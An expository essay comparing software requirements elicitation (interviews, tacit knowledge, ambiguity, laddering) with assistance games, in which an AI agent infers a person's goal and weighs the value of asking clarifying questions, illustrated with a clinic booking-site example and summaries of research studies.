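# What software requirements elicitation teaches about AI systems that ask about goals

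## Requirements elicitation and assistance games

Requirements elicitation means consulting people and documents to find out what a planned system must do. Software engineering researchers have studied it since the 1970s. It matters because a customer's first request rarely contains enough information to build from. AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task with little supervision) now receive the same kind of request. Someone types a sentence or two, and the agent must either start work or ask something first. AI researchers have a theory of that choice based on the assistance game, a formal model in which a person and an agent share one goal that only the person knows at the start.

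The two lines of research have had little contact. Requirements researchers have observed and surveyed many human analysts, but they have seldom quantified the value of asking a question. Work on assistance games starts from that value, but for most of the field's history, researchers tested the approach only in toy environments with a handful of possible goals.

### From first interview to agreed specification

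Suppose a clinic manager asks for a booking website and gives no other details. An analyst questions the stakeholders and writes down what they need. A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system, pays for it or is affected by it, so there are many besides the manager. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's reference work on software engineering, lists eleven typical stakeholder groups, including regulators, support staff and people the project could harm if it succeeds.

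Zowghi and Coulin's survey *Requirements Elicitation* divides the work into five activities. The analyst first studies the setting, including how the clinic takes bookings now, who answers the telephone and which rules govern patient records. The analyst then looks for sources of requirements, including old forms, manuals and the existing appointment system, works out which stakeholders to consult and who can speak for them, and picks techniques to suit the project. The last activity is eliciting the requirements themselves. Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021), in *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, summarise NaPiRE, a recurring international survey of practitioners, in which interviews, facilitated meetings and prototypes were the most frequent techniques. In their own interviews with 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies, meetings and workshops were the most common,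 except in small projects.

The analyst still has to analyze what stakeholders say in these sessions. The manager may say that the site needs a login page, which is a solution, without stating the problem it would solve. The *SWEBOK Guide* recommends asking why repeatedly until the stakeholder answers that the problem would remain without this; two or three rounds are often enough. The analyst then writes a specification in which each requirement has only one possible reading and can be tested. "The site must be easy to use" is ambiguous and untestable, while "a new patient can book a first appointment without telephoning" can at least be tested. Finally, the stakeholders validate the specification by reviewing it or trying a prototype, and their objections usually lead the analyst to ask more questions. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* describes the whole sequence as "reaching an agreement on what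 software is to be constructed".

Reaching agreement on requirements takes more than asking good questions. Zowghi and Coulin describe an analyst who also chairs group sessions, mediates between stakeholders who want incompatible things, and represents the testers and maintainers who have not yet joined the project.

Finished requirements are often incomplete, because some needs never reach the engineers, or ambiguous, because some needs reach them in words that allow several readings. One requirement leads to many design decisions, and each of those to many decisions in the code, so a mistake found late forces rework at every level below it. Part of the cause of these failures is tacit knowledge, which is relevant knowledge that a person has but does not pass on, for whatever reason. There are other causes too. According to Zowghi and Coulin, stakeholders may not know what is technically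 feasible, and sometimes they do not know what they want. They also change their minds during the interviews, so elicitation can itself alter the requirements it is meant to establish. The Swedish practitioners reported similar problems. They had trouble understanding and ranking stakeholders' needs, and the requirements kept changing. Practitioners can report only the misunderstandings they discovered, so surveys of this kind probably undercount the needs that nobody mentioned.

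Analysts have no test for whether a list of requirements is complete. Zowghi and Coulin write that, in practice, elicitation often ends when time or money runs out.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the assistance game its best-known form, under the name in their title. They started from an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and infers what that person is after. Their complaint was that watching is a poor way to learn. A person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot looks on teaches it rather little; it would go better if the person explained the steps and the robot asked what the button with the steam symbol is for. Their model therefore has two players, and these parts:

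- a set of states *s*, which describe how things stand at each moment;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the agent;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, once both have acted;
- a set of possible goals, each written as a value of a parameter θ;
- a reward that depends on the state, on both actions and on θ, and that is the same for both players;
- a prior, the probability of each starting state and goal, which both players know;
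- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

An assistance game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal, θ. Only the person sees θ. At each step, the person and the agent both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because the reward depends on θ, the agent gains by learning it and the person gains by teaching it, though neither aim is written into the model.

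The agent keeps a belief *b*(θ), a probability for each goal. The list of possible goals to which it gives any probability is its hypothesis set. When the person does or says something, *a*, the agent revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

new *b*(θ) = P(*a* | *s*, θ) × *b*(θ) ÷ the sum of P(*a* | *s*, θ′) × *b*(θ′) over all goals θ′

The term P(*a* | *s*, θ) is the probability that a person with goal θ would give answer *a* in state *s*. It is the agent's answer model, its assumption about how a person's answers depend on that person's goal. Everything the agent learns depends on this model. The rule also cannot raise a goal's probability above zero if it starts there, whatever the person answers, because it updates probabilities only by multiplying them.

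Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that both players can act optimally using strategies that depend only on the current state and the agent's belief, so the agent can discard the conversation once it has updated its probabilities. This reduces the two-player problem to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, which is much easier than the general two-player case but often still too hard to solve exactly.

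An example from the same paper shows why the person's side matters. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items; the robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Let θ be the worth of a paperclip and 1 − θ the worth of a staple, and suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that the person wants staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. So an informed person should sometimes choose an action that is worth less in itself in order to convey what they want, and an agent that takes every action at face value will misread them.

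The definition of an assistance game treats speaking as an action like any other. Asking "Who is the site for?" is one of the agent's actions, with a penalty and consequences, and replying is one of the person's. These exchanges don't require language. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two simulated players learned to collect objects together, though only one of them knew which objects counted. The assistant learned to move into its partner's field of view, and the partner stepped closer only if the object was worth collecting. The paper describes the assistant's behavior as asking a question, and it emerged from training on the shared reward alone.

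### The clinic in numbers

The clinic's request fits this form, with two possible goals. The agent gives probability 0.6 to a site for new patients, who need to register and find out what the clinic offers, and 0.4 to a site for existing patients, who want to rebook quickly. The right design is worth 100 and the wrong one 20. Asking a question subtracts 5 from this value, for the manager's time and the delay. We assume for now that the manager always answers correctly.

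| Agent's action | Worth if the site is for new patients (0.6) | Worth if it is for existing patients (0.4) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build for new patients | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Build for existing patients | 20 | 100 | 52 |
| Ask, then build | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the agent acts at once, its best choice is to build for new patients, which yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 on average. With a perfect answer it always builds the right site and gets 100. The difference, 32, is the value of information: how much better the agent expects to do if it gets an answer before it acts. After the cost of the question, 27 remains. (Information gain is a separate measure, which counts how much an answer reduces the agent's uncertainty, in bits, whether or not its action changes.)

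It is a strong assumption that the manager always answers correctly. Suppose the answer model instead has the manager name the wrong group one time in ten, perhaps because the manager is thinking of the patients who complained last week. The agent hears "new patients" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and its belief in that goal rises from 0.6 to 0.54 ÷ 0.58, about 0.93. If it hears "existing patients", its belief in that goal rises from 0.4 to about 0.86. Either way, the agent builds what the manager named. It is right nine times in ten, so its expected payoff is 92. The answer is now worth 24, or 19 after subtracting 5 for asking, so asking is still worthwhile, though by less than with a perfect answer.

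These figures are the agent's own estimates, and they hold only if the site's true purpose is among the hypotheses the agent considers. The site might be for the receptionists, who book on behalf of callers. An agent that gave this possibility zero probability would still compute 32, ask its question about two kinds of patient, and then confidently build the site for the wrong users.

A faulty answer model can do similar damage even when the right goal is on the list. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) work through a case in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks and the person has one of two shapes in mind. The robot assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone. At one point, a block to the side is the only good move for the person's true shape, while a block to the side and a block on top are equally good for the other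 shape. Seeing a block to the side can therefore at most double the odds of the true shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a probability below one third, the probability stays below one half (0.3 rises to about 0.46), and the robot completes the other shape. A block on top would only mislead the robot further, so the person can no longer prevent the mistake. In their solution, the robot expects people to choose moves partly to inform it, so a block to the side is enough to identify the true shape.

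Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found a related effect in simulations that varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing from watching, while one that assumed perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many goals that share the same best course of action. The robot did best with an assumption in between. The "person" was an algorithm, so the result describes the mathematics of the answer model and does not show how real people respond to questions.

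Assistance games, as originally formulated, also assume that the person knows the goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who learns by trial what is rewarding while a robot sees only the person's choices, not the rewards. The people who did best alone were not always the ones the robot could help most. It could matter more that their choices conveyed what they had learned. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, one of the paper's researchers called the original premise "very weird" because people often cannot tell whether they will like something before they try it, a difficulty that would be familiar to requirements analysts.

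### Where analyst and agent differ

The analyst and the agent both work towards someone else's purpose, starting from an informal and incomplete statement of it. Both interpret answers through assumptions about the person giving them, and for both, asking questions takes time or effort. The parallel is close enough that the evidence on analysts is worth reading, but it is weaker in four respects.

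The most fundamental difference is the number of stakeholders. A standard assistance game has one person with one goal, fixed before the game begins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention several people with competing objectives only as an extension worth considering. At the clinic, the manager may want fewer missed appointments, the receptionists fewer calls and the patients an appointment this week. In that case there is no θ to discover, and the analyst has to help the stakeholders negotiate one, which the basic model doesn't cover.

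An analyst's interviews precede weeks or months of other people's work, while an agent may be able to produce a working draft in the time it takes the manager to reply, which makes drafting an alternative to asking. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that elicitation matters more when AI systems generate code quickly, because the main difficulty moves from how to build something to what exactly to build. The paper also holds that language models do not by themselves negotiate requirements or resolve conflicts between stakeholders, which would leave those parts of the analyst's job to people.

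The agent in assistance-game theory has ideal memory, since its belief summarizes everything relevant it has seen. A language-model agent has the text of the current session and any notes left from earlier ones. An analyst who has worked for three clinics brings that experience to the next project, and leaves behind a specification from which later engineers can learn what the software was for.

The last difference is that an agent can act alone. An analyst normally hands the specification to others, and stakeholders review it and catch misunderstandings before anyone builds much. An agent can ask, interpret the answer, build the site and put it online in a single run, so a misreading goes into the product unless someone has added a check. Even if the agent asks questions as well as the analyst does, its errors are therefore more likely to reach the product.

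### Attempts to connect the two fields

Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, appear to have been the first to call AI safety a requirements problem; they knew of no earlier case. Their examples are King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and a hypothetical superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and converts the world into them. They argue that a requirements engineer would see both as cases where somebody did not state a requirement precisely enough. Formal logic removes ambiguity from the wording, but someone must still tie the symbol for "paperclip" to objects in the world, and they see no general solution for incompleteness. They tentatively conclude that a perfect specification may be impossible, and they concede that even a perfect one would not help if the machine did not intend to follow it.

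Kaindl and Ferdigg also identify a gap in requirements theory. In the formulation they build on, the engineer looks for plans that satisfy stakeholders' goals, quality constraints and preferences under a set of domain assumptions. Every goal belongs to a stakeholder, so the theory has no place for the goals a superintelligence would presumably form on its own while running. Kaindl and Ferdigg call for an extended theory but do not supply one.

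Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also opened with Midas but drew a different lesson, which was that designers should build a machine to converge on the right purpose over time instead of giving it a fixed one. Analysts work in repeated rounds, with corrections, so this approach is closer to their practice than the search for a perfect specification is. Yet the 2016 paper cites no requirements research, and Kaindl and Ferdigg cite nothing on assistance games. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) approached the matter from AI policy and argued that many open alignment problems are "broad systems engineering problems, not ML research problems".

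*Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) was an early test of the theory with a language model. It applied the principle that a query to the human is "treated like any other action" by fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, to choose between answering and asking. Human labellers wrote clarifying questions and replies for 611 vague factual questions, which produced 1,771 short dialogues. Another 12,311 examples paired clear questions with immediate answers. On vague questions, the fine-tuned model's answers were exactly correct 16.1% of the time, compared with 14.0% for a model that could not ask. On clear questions, accuracy hardly changed. The model almost never asked needlessly, but the researchers reported that it failed to ask 44.6% of the time when the question was vague. They attributed this to the training data, in which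 most examples were direct answers. Balancing the two kinds of example cut that failure rate to 7.1%, but overall accuracy fell below that of the model that could not ask, probably because the balanced set was so much smaller.

The gain was small, and the replies came from a simulated user, a second copy of GPT-3. When the researchers forced the model to seek clarification of clear questions, its accuracy on them fell from 24.2% to 20.5%, which they took as a sign that the simulated user answered badly. The model also imitated human helpers rather than calculating the value of information. The experiment still matters historically because it showed that the decision to ask depends heavily on what the training examples reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which scaled assistance games far beyond the ten or so goals of earlier work, makes a related criticism of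 reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings. The criticism is that this method aims at single responses that raters like, and so discourages clarifying questions.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the two players repeat many times. In requirements engineering, *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) proposes that engineers use the failures of machine-learning systems as evidence for refining requirements, and *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) applies requirements engineering to the safety of AI agents at the design stage. There is less evidence on the asking itself. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey from November 2026, describes a project that interviewed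 six employees about trust before designing a chatbot for a personnel department. According to the survey, one can trace how the interviews led to the design, but there is still no comparative evidence on how complete or effective the elicitation was.

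## What people know but do not say

A stakeholder can answer every question truthfully and still leave out the fact the design depends on. The clinic manager may never mention that many first appointments come through a referring doctor, because everyone at the clinic knows it. Requirements researchers call this tacit knowledge, even though the manager could easily put it into words.

### The framework

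Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking Tacit Knowledge for Requirements Engineering*, proposed a framework that breaks knowledge into units. A unit can be a fact, a wish, a belief, a rule or a procedure, and it may sit in a person's head or in a document. Four properties determine whether it reaches the analyst:

- *relevant*: the unit matters to the system under discussion;
- *accessible*: a given person can use it to reason, act or decide;
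- *expressible*: the person who has it can put it into words;
- *articulated*: that person has actually said it.

Communication succeeds when the analyst gains access to relevant knowledge that the stakeholder already had access to. It can fail at several points. A receptionist who can hear in a caller's voice that an appointment cannot wait may be unable to express what they know. The manager could put the fact about referring doctors into words but has not done so.

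People also get half of a thought out. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, build on the framework to define this case. Let *k*\* be what the stakeholder has in mind and *k* the related thing they say. Then *k*\* is tacit if all of these hold:

relevant(*k*\*), accessible to the stakeholder(*k*\*), not expressible(*k*\*), articulated(*k*), not accessible to the analyst(*k*\*)

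One interviewee wanted an app that showed the time until the next bus and the bus's position. The analyst could not see why the position mattered. The interviewee wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, because in a traffic jam a passenger might do better to switch to other transport. The request for the bus's position was *k*, and the wish to switch was *k*\*.

Three of the four classes of knowledge get their names from a US Department of Defense press briefing, where Donald Rumsfeld spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Requirements researchers added the fourth, the unknown known, which is their name for tacit knowledge.

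| Class | Stakeholder | Analyst | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Has said it | Has understood it | Patients want to book online |
| Known unknown | Has it but has not said it | Knows or suspects that it exists | How receptionists take bookings now |
| Unknown known | Has it but has not passed it on | Does not suspect that it exists | Referring doctors make many of the bookings |
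| Unknown unknown | Does not have it | Does not have it | A rule on patient records that nobody has looked up |

Analysts can ask about known unknowns, but they usually need another source, such as a document or a different stakeholder, to discover unknown unknowns. In one interview that Ferrari and colleagues ran, the analyst and interviewee discussed the functions and safety of a smart lift at length, but neither thought of certification.

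Unknown knowns are harder to plan for because they have several causes. *Unknown knowns* (2011) lists four: people may withhold knowledge for their own advantage, fail to realise its value, try to share it but not find the words, or not know that they have it. A well-chosen question will probably help a manager who did not realise that the referring doctors mattered. It will help less with a receptionist who cannot put a skill into words, and little with someone who has a reason to keep quiet.

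### Skills without words

Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, had earlier argued more broadly that people cannot describe much of what they do. Their simplest example is tying shoelaces, which people explain very badly because they teach one another by showing the knot. A sailor may do better, having words for knots and their parts. Ethnographers also find that how people say they weave a basket, choose a chief or write a program differs from how they do it, which social scientists call the say-do problem. Goguen and Linde advise, "Don't ask people to describe activities that they do not normally describe", and add that anyone who does ask should not believe the answers.

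They also describe what happens when the questioner's categories do not fit the person. In a survey interview they reproduce, the interviewer asks whether the respondent is a Republican, a Democrat, an Independent "or what". The respondent first answers "As a person", rejects both parties, and finally explains that they are a Jehovah's Witness and look to God's kingdom for government. In conversation this would start an interesting exchange, but survey rules forbid the interviewer to pursue it, so the answer was probably recorded as "other" or "don't know". An open-ended interview avoids imposing such categories, but it cannot give people words for things they have never had to describe.

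Analysts often rely on introspection, imagining what they would want if they had the stakeholder's job. Goguen and Linde considered this the most common source of requirements and an unreliable one. Interface designers who watched recordings of beginners using a new interface were shocked by what they saw as incompetence. When a word processor did something odd, the beginners seemed to accept that computers are sometimes puzzling and did not try to work out why. A language-model agent takes a similar shortcut when it fills the gaps in a request with whatever clinics usually want.

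Goguen and Linde recommended recording and analysing real interactions at work, while conceding that requirements engineers had hardly tried this. They argue from examples in linguistics and ethnography, not from a comparison of the requirements that different methods produce. Their argument is also stronger for skills than for purposes. The receptionists may never be able to explain how they judge urgency, and an agent that can only exchange messages with them cannot watch them work. But the manager can say in one sentence who the site is for, if somebody asks a question open enough to allow that answer.

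### Ambiguity as a clue

Stakeholders will not volunteer everything, so an analyst needs some sign that information is missing. Ferrari and colleagues argue that ambiguity is such a sign. When a remark makes no sense to the analyst, or could mean more than one thing, the analyst asks about it, and the stakeholder's explanation often reveals something they would otherwise have left unsaid.

They drew this from 34 simulated interviews with 18 people, each with one or more ideas for new software. Seven were software engineers, and eleven were experts in other fields, including art history, agronomy, health care and property valuation. Alessio Ferrari, the first author, played the analyst in every interview. He let people talk freely, asked about whatever was new to him, and noted each remark that struck him as ambiguous. The notes and tape recordings yielded 232 such remarks.

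Few of the fragments contained the vague words and tangled grammar that researchers look for in written requirements. Most depended on what Ferrari had in mind at that moment. In the study's model, an analyst interprets a remark and then checks whether the interpretation fits the system's goals, the requirements so far, the facts of the field and a rough mental design of the product. Ferrari could not interpret an art historian's phrase "connoisseurship method" at all. He understood a remark about recycling fines but thought it was wrong because he had never heard of such fines. He then learned that the interviewee's town did fine residents who sorted their rubbish badly.

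The researchers then judged what each ambiguity had helped to uncover:

| What came to light | Domain experts | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge about the domain | 61% | 12% |
| Tacit knowledge about requirements | 15% | 59% |
| Tacit knowledge about goals | 8% | 4% |
| Something neither side had known | 12% | 16% |
| Nothing | 4% | 9% |

Goals rarely surfaced in either group. People may state their goals plainly and keep only details to themselves, or hidden goals may produce few odd remarks for an interviewer to notice. The figures can't show which explanation is right, because they are shares of the ambiguities that Ferrari noticed. Ferrari and colleagues suspect that a business analyst, who is more used to asking about motives, would have uncovered more.

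The art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that the photo libraries he relied on kept many of the relevant pictures only on paper, but he did not think this mattered and said nothing. Ferrari assumed that the pictures were digital and asked whether they were .jpg or .tiff files. The art historian asked whether the point was important, and then replied that a digital archive did not exist. Ferrari's question brought this out, despite its false assumption, because the art historian felt free to reject the assumption. The project might have gone ahead without the pictures it needed if he had simply picked a file format.

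In the other case, a physician wanted software to predict a patient's disease from skin symptoms and other signs. He explained that general practitioners who could not identify a skin condition sent too many patients to the dermatologist, and he and Ferrari agreed that the software should reduce these visits. When Ferrari asked which needless referrals were the most frequent, the physician mentioned patients whose doctor had given them an antihistamine when they should have had an antibiotic. These were wrong diagnoses rather than needless referrals, and Ferrari pointed out that they did not fit the agreed goal. The physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said that the main objective was actually that general practitioners should recognise when a condition could be severe, rather than that they should send fewer patients to the dermatologist. Software designed to cut referrals might have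 discouraged some of the referrals that this second goal calls for.

Ferrari and colleagues class the physician's second goal as an unknown unknown, because it took the contradiction to bring it out. The basic assistance game does not allow for this, since it assumes that the person knows θ from the start. (Goals can also change later, while the work is under way, which is a separate difficulty.)

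The cases are better evidence than the percentages. Ferrari and colleagues call their article a vision paper and ask readers not to draw general conclusions from the numbers. Ferrari, a specialist in detecting ambiguity, conducted all the interviews. He and his co-authors then sorted the fragments into categories they had developed from the same fragments. The two groups are not strictly comparable either. Ferrari finished the interviews with software engineers before the team had worked out its theory of tacit knowledge, and he held most of those with domain experts afterwards, when he knew what to listen for.

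### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Ambiguity helps only an analyst who notices it. One interviewee wanted an automatic baby swing that would soothe her daughter with "novelty in the movement". Ferrari took this to mean that the swing should vary its frequency, and because that reading was plausible, he did not ask. When they later discussed the controls, she said that one could choose sequences such as three movements in this direction and two in that one, which showed that she had meant changes in direction.

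The worst outcome for an analyst is to misunderstand a stakeholder without either of them noticing. Both think the matter is settled, so neither has a reason to raise it again, and something the stakeholder did say becomes an unknown known. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that this is the only kind of ambiguity that can't lead the analyst to the tacit knowledge during the interview, unless a later remark contradicts the wrong reading. Such misunderstandings made up 7% of the ambiguities with domain experts and 1% with software engineers. These figures can include only misunderstandings that later came to light, so the true shares are probably higher.

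The same mistake can stop an agent from asking further questions. Suppose the manager says that the site is for "new referrals", meaning the doctors who send them, and the agent understands "new patients". The answer model from the earlier example allows for one wrong answer in ten, so the agent's belief in new patients rises from 0.6 to about 0.93. Asking again now has no value to the agent, because even the opposite answer would only lower that belief to 0.6, and the agent would still build for new patients.

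Ferrari caught some of his own misunderstandings by summarising what he had heard and letting the interviewee correct him. Analysts can also review a recording of the interview. In *Interview Review* (Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues, 2017), 38 students paired up as analysts and customers for interviews of about 20 minutes. Two of the researchers then listened to ten of the 19 recordings and marked every ambiguity they heard, along with those the student analyst had evidently noticed. Of the 82 ambiguities, the reviewers alone found 46%, the student analysts alone found 28%, and both found 26%. Reviewing 2 hours and 37 minutes of audio took one reviewer 5 hours and the other more than eight and a half. The reviewers were also far more experienced than the students, which could explain much of what they found.

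A follow-up removed that advantage by using students as reviewers too. Ferrari and Gnesi (2018), in *Interview review*, report on 42 students at two universities. Each analyst and another reviewer listened to the recording of the analyst's interview. Of all the ambiguities found, 68% emerged only in the review. The analysts and the other reviewers found significantly different ones, so a second listener is worth having even when the analyst also listens again. However, the comparison doesn't measure what stakeholders said when someone followed up on the ambiguities. Experienced analysts might also miss fewer during the interview.

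Reviewing takes a language-model agent little effort, because it already has a transcript and can reread it in seconds. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, tested this kind of review at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. Their system, LENS, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to process transcripts of twelve interviews, each about an hour long. It first extracted the requirements people had stated. It then combined the transcript with a list of the company's software tools to infer unstated requirements, and gave a reason and the relevant passage for each.

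In one interview, a stakeholder asked for a single place to see how the company's security analysts were performing. LENS extracted that request and inferred two more requirements: a tool to write up notes of one-to-one meetings automatically, and another to transcribe and screen recorded calls, a task that took two hours per analyst each month. Two experts at the company who were not authors rated the inferred requirements and, on average, judged that 75% offered useful automation or time savings. At its best setting, LENS found every stated requirement on the researchers' list, but 27% of the stated requirements it extracted were not on that list. At the setting that produced the most varied output, that share rose to 59%.

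Sivakumar and colleagues define a latent requirement as a plausible opportunity for software that the stakeholder did not articulate. The stakeholder may not have had it in mind, so LENS produces informed guesses rather than tacit knowledge. Ratings of usefulness also don't measure how many real needs the system missed. The researchers present the guesses as material for the next conversation with stakeholders, which seems the right use for them because they can raise possibilities that neither side had mentioned.

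### When the true goal is not on the list

In an assistance game, the agent can only learn about goals in its hypothesis set, which is the list of goals it considers possible. A known unknown corresponds to uncertainty about which goal on the list is the right one. An unknown known can be a goal missing from the list, like the site for receptionists in the earlier example.

Suppose the clinic's site may be for referring doctors, who want to book on behalf of their patients. The true probabilities are 0.42 for new patients, 0.28 for existing patients and 0.30 for referring doctors. The agent has only the two groups of patients on its list. It gives them 0.6 and 0.4, as before, and these are exactly the right proportions between the two (0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.6). The right design is still worth 100 and a wrong one 20. The manager answers correctly whenever the question allows it, and otherwise picks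 one of the options on offer. Before subtracting 5 for a question, the options compare as follows:

| Agent's action | Worth by the agent's estimate | True expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Build for new patients at once | 68 | 53.6 |
| Ask "New or existing patients?", then build | 100 | 76 |
| Ask "Who will use the site?", then build | 100 | 100 |

Building the site immediately succeeds with probability 0.42, so its expected value is 0.42 × 100 + 0.58 × 20 = 53.6. Asking the two-option question first leads to the right site unless the site is for referring doctors, which has probability 0.30, so its expected value is 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 20 = 76. The open question lets the manager say that the site is for referring doctors.

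The agent expects 100 from either question, so it has no reason to prefer the open one. If the open question had a slight drawback, such as a free-text reply taking the manager longer, the agent would choose the two-option question and lose 24 in expected worth to avoid losing perhaps 1 or 2. More generally, if the missing goal has probability *m*, the open question is worth 80*m* more than the two-option question. The agent has implicitly set *m* to zero. A rough estimate of how often its lists are incomplete would be enough for it to choose the open question, even without knowing what the missing goal is.

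The table understates the value of the two-option question, because a real manager might say "neither", just as the art historian refused to choose a file format. It overstates the value of the open question, which helps only if the manager thinks of the doctors and the agent can add a goal to its list. If the agent can't add one and both of its existing goals make the answer "referring doctors" impossible, Bayes' rule would have it divide zero by zero. If its answer model allows for random slips, it may treat the answer as noise and keep its beliefs at 0.6 and 0.4.

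### Generating new candidate goals

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with Open-Universe Assistance Games. These replace the single, fixed θ of the 2016 paper on assistance games with a set of goals in ordinary language, {θ¹, θ², …}, that can grow, shrink and change at every step. The reward is the number of current goals the agent has satisfied. Someone who wants help with grocery shopping might begin with "buy cake ingredients", go on to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" after the agent asks a question.

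No one can calculate exact probabilities over every goal that a sentence might express. Ma and colleagues therefore use language models to approximate the calculation and make no claim that the result is optimal. Their method, GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), repeats a cycle as the conversation goes on:

1. A language model reads the latest exchange and the current candidates, revises them and proposes new ones. It may propose goals that the person has only hinted at.
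2. The method drops candidates that have become unlikely or that the agent has already achieved.
3. A language model ranks what remains. In one version it simply picks the likeliest candidate. In the other it compares candidates two at a time and judges which is likelier, given the conversation.
4. Another model call chooses the next action. It sees which candidates are well supported and which are doubtful, so it can act on the former or ask about the latter.

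The pairwise version scores candidates by comparing them two at a time. When one candidate beats another, it gets two winning points and the other gets two losing points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one winning point; if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one losing point. The score is α ÷ (α + β), where α is the winning points plus one and β is the losing points plus one. This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few trials. The agent treats a candidate as settled if its score is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Three straight wins are enough, since they give 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. A candidate with one defeat needs eight wins.

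Bayesian probabilities over a list of goals must add up to 1, so when the true goal is missing, the listed goals share its probability. GOOD's scores have no fixed total, and this difference matters at the clinic. If the language model judges every candidate unlikely, all the scores stay low, none qualifies, and the agent has grounds to keep asking. But language models may not reliably make that judgement when the right goal is absent, and one of the experiments suggests that much depends on having the right goal on the list.

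Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the list contained 20 candidates, four rewordings of each of five answer options, so the correct answer was always present. Pairwise comparison ranked a correct candidate first every time, while simpler prompts did so 56% to 63% of the time. In the other condition, a model generated ten candidates from the question alone, and pairwise comparison fell to 33%, no better than most of the other methods. A model that answered directly, without a list of goals, scored 37%, a difference of one question. Ranking was therefore nearly solved on this test when the right candidate was available, and the failures came from generating candidates. However, quiz questions only loosely resemble a person's purposes, and a real agent could have asked the person for more information.

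The main experiments covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of programming task. Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an agent that used the full conversation and another that used only a summary, and language models scored the results. In each domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both alternatives on the task, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The gaps were largest for the robot and for programming. But GOOD had seven configurations and each alternative had only one, so the best of the seven had an advantage from chance alone. GOOD also scored far higher on whether a reader could trace each action to a goal, but that measure penalised agents that displayed no goals. In a small check, human raters ranked the methods much as the language model did, with correlations of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot.

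A language model simulated the users in these conversations. It received a written profile, such as that of a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake, and replied to the agent in character. Most of what the agent had to find out was therefore already written down, and the simulated user could repeat it when asked. In the terms of Gervasi and colleagues, nearly everything relevant was accessible and expressible and only needed articulating. A person like the physician, who found his main objective only after ten seconds of silence, would be a much harder test.

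## Which ways of asking draw out the most

A clinic manager who has never mentioned the referring doctors may mention them if the analyst asks differently. Researchers have tested more than forty techniques for questioning stakeholders but can compare only a handful.

In an *open interview*, the analyst has a topic but no fixed questions. The analyst asks how patients book now, and the manager replies that nearly all of them telephone and that Monday mornings are dreadful. When the analyst asks what goes wrong on Mondays, the manager says that people ring to cancel and new patients can't get through. The analyst learns about the cancellations only because the manager happened to complain about Mondays.

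In a *structured interview*, the analyst prepares the questions in advance and asks all of them. The article *interviewing for knowledge* recommends mixing open, closed and probing questions and moving from the general to the specific. For example, the analyst might ask who makes bookings, and the manager might answer "the patients". The next question on the list, whether anyone ever books for somebody else, then reminds the manager of the referring doctors.

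In *laddering*, the analyst starts from one thing the person has said, asks why to find its purpose, and asks how to find ways of achieving that purpose. Suppose the manager wants the site to send reminders. The analyst asks why, and the manager says that fewer patients would miss appointments. Asked why that matters, the manager says that an empty slot costs the clinic money. The analyst then asks how else the clinic could fill empty slots, and the manager suggests offering them to people who want to come sooner. The analyst has now found a requirement that nobody had mentioned, a waiting list. The analyst arranges the answers as a tree, with purposes at the top and ways of serving them below. The repeated "why" that the *SWEBOK Guide* recommends is the upward half of this technique.

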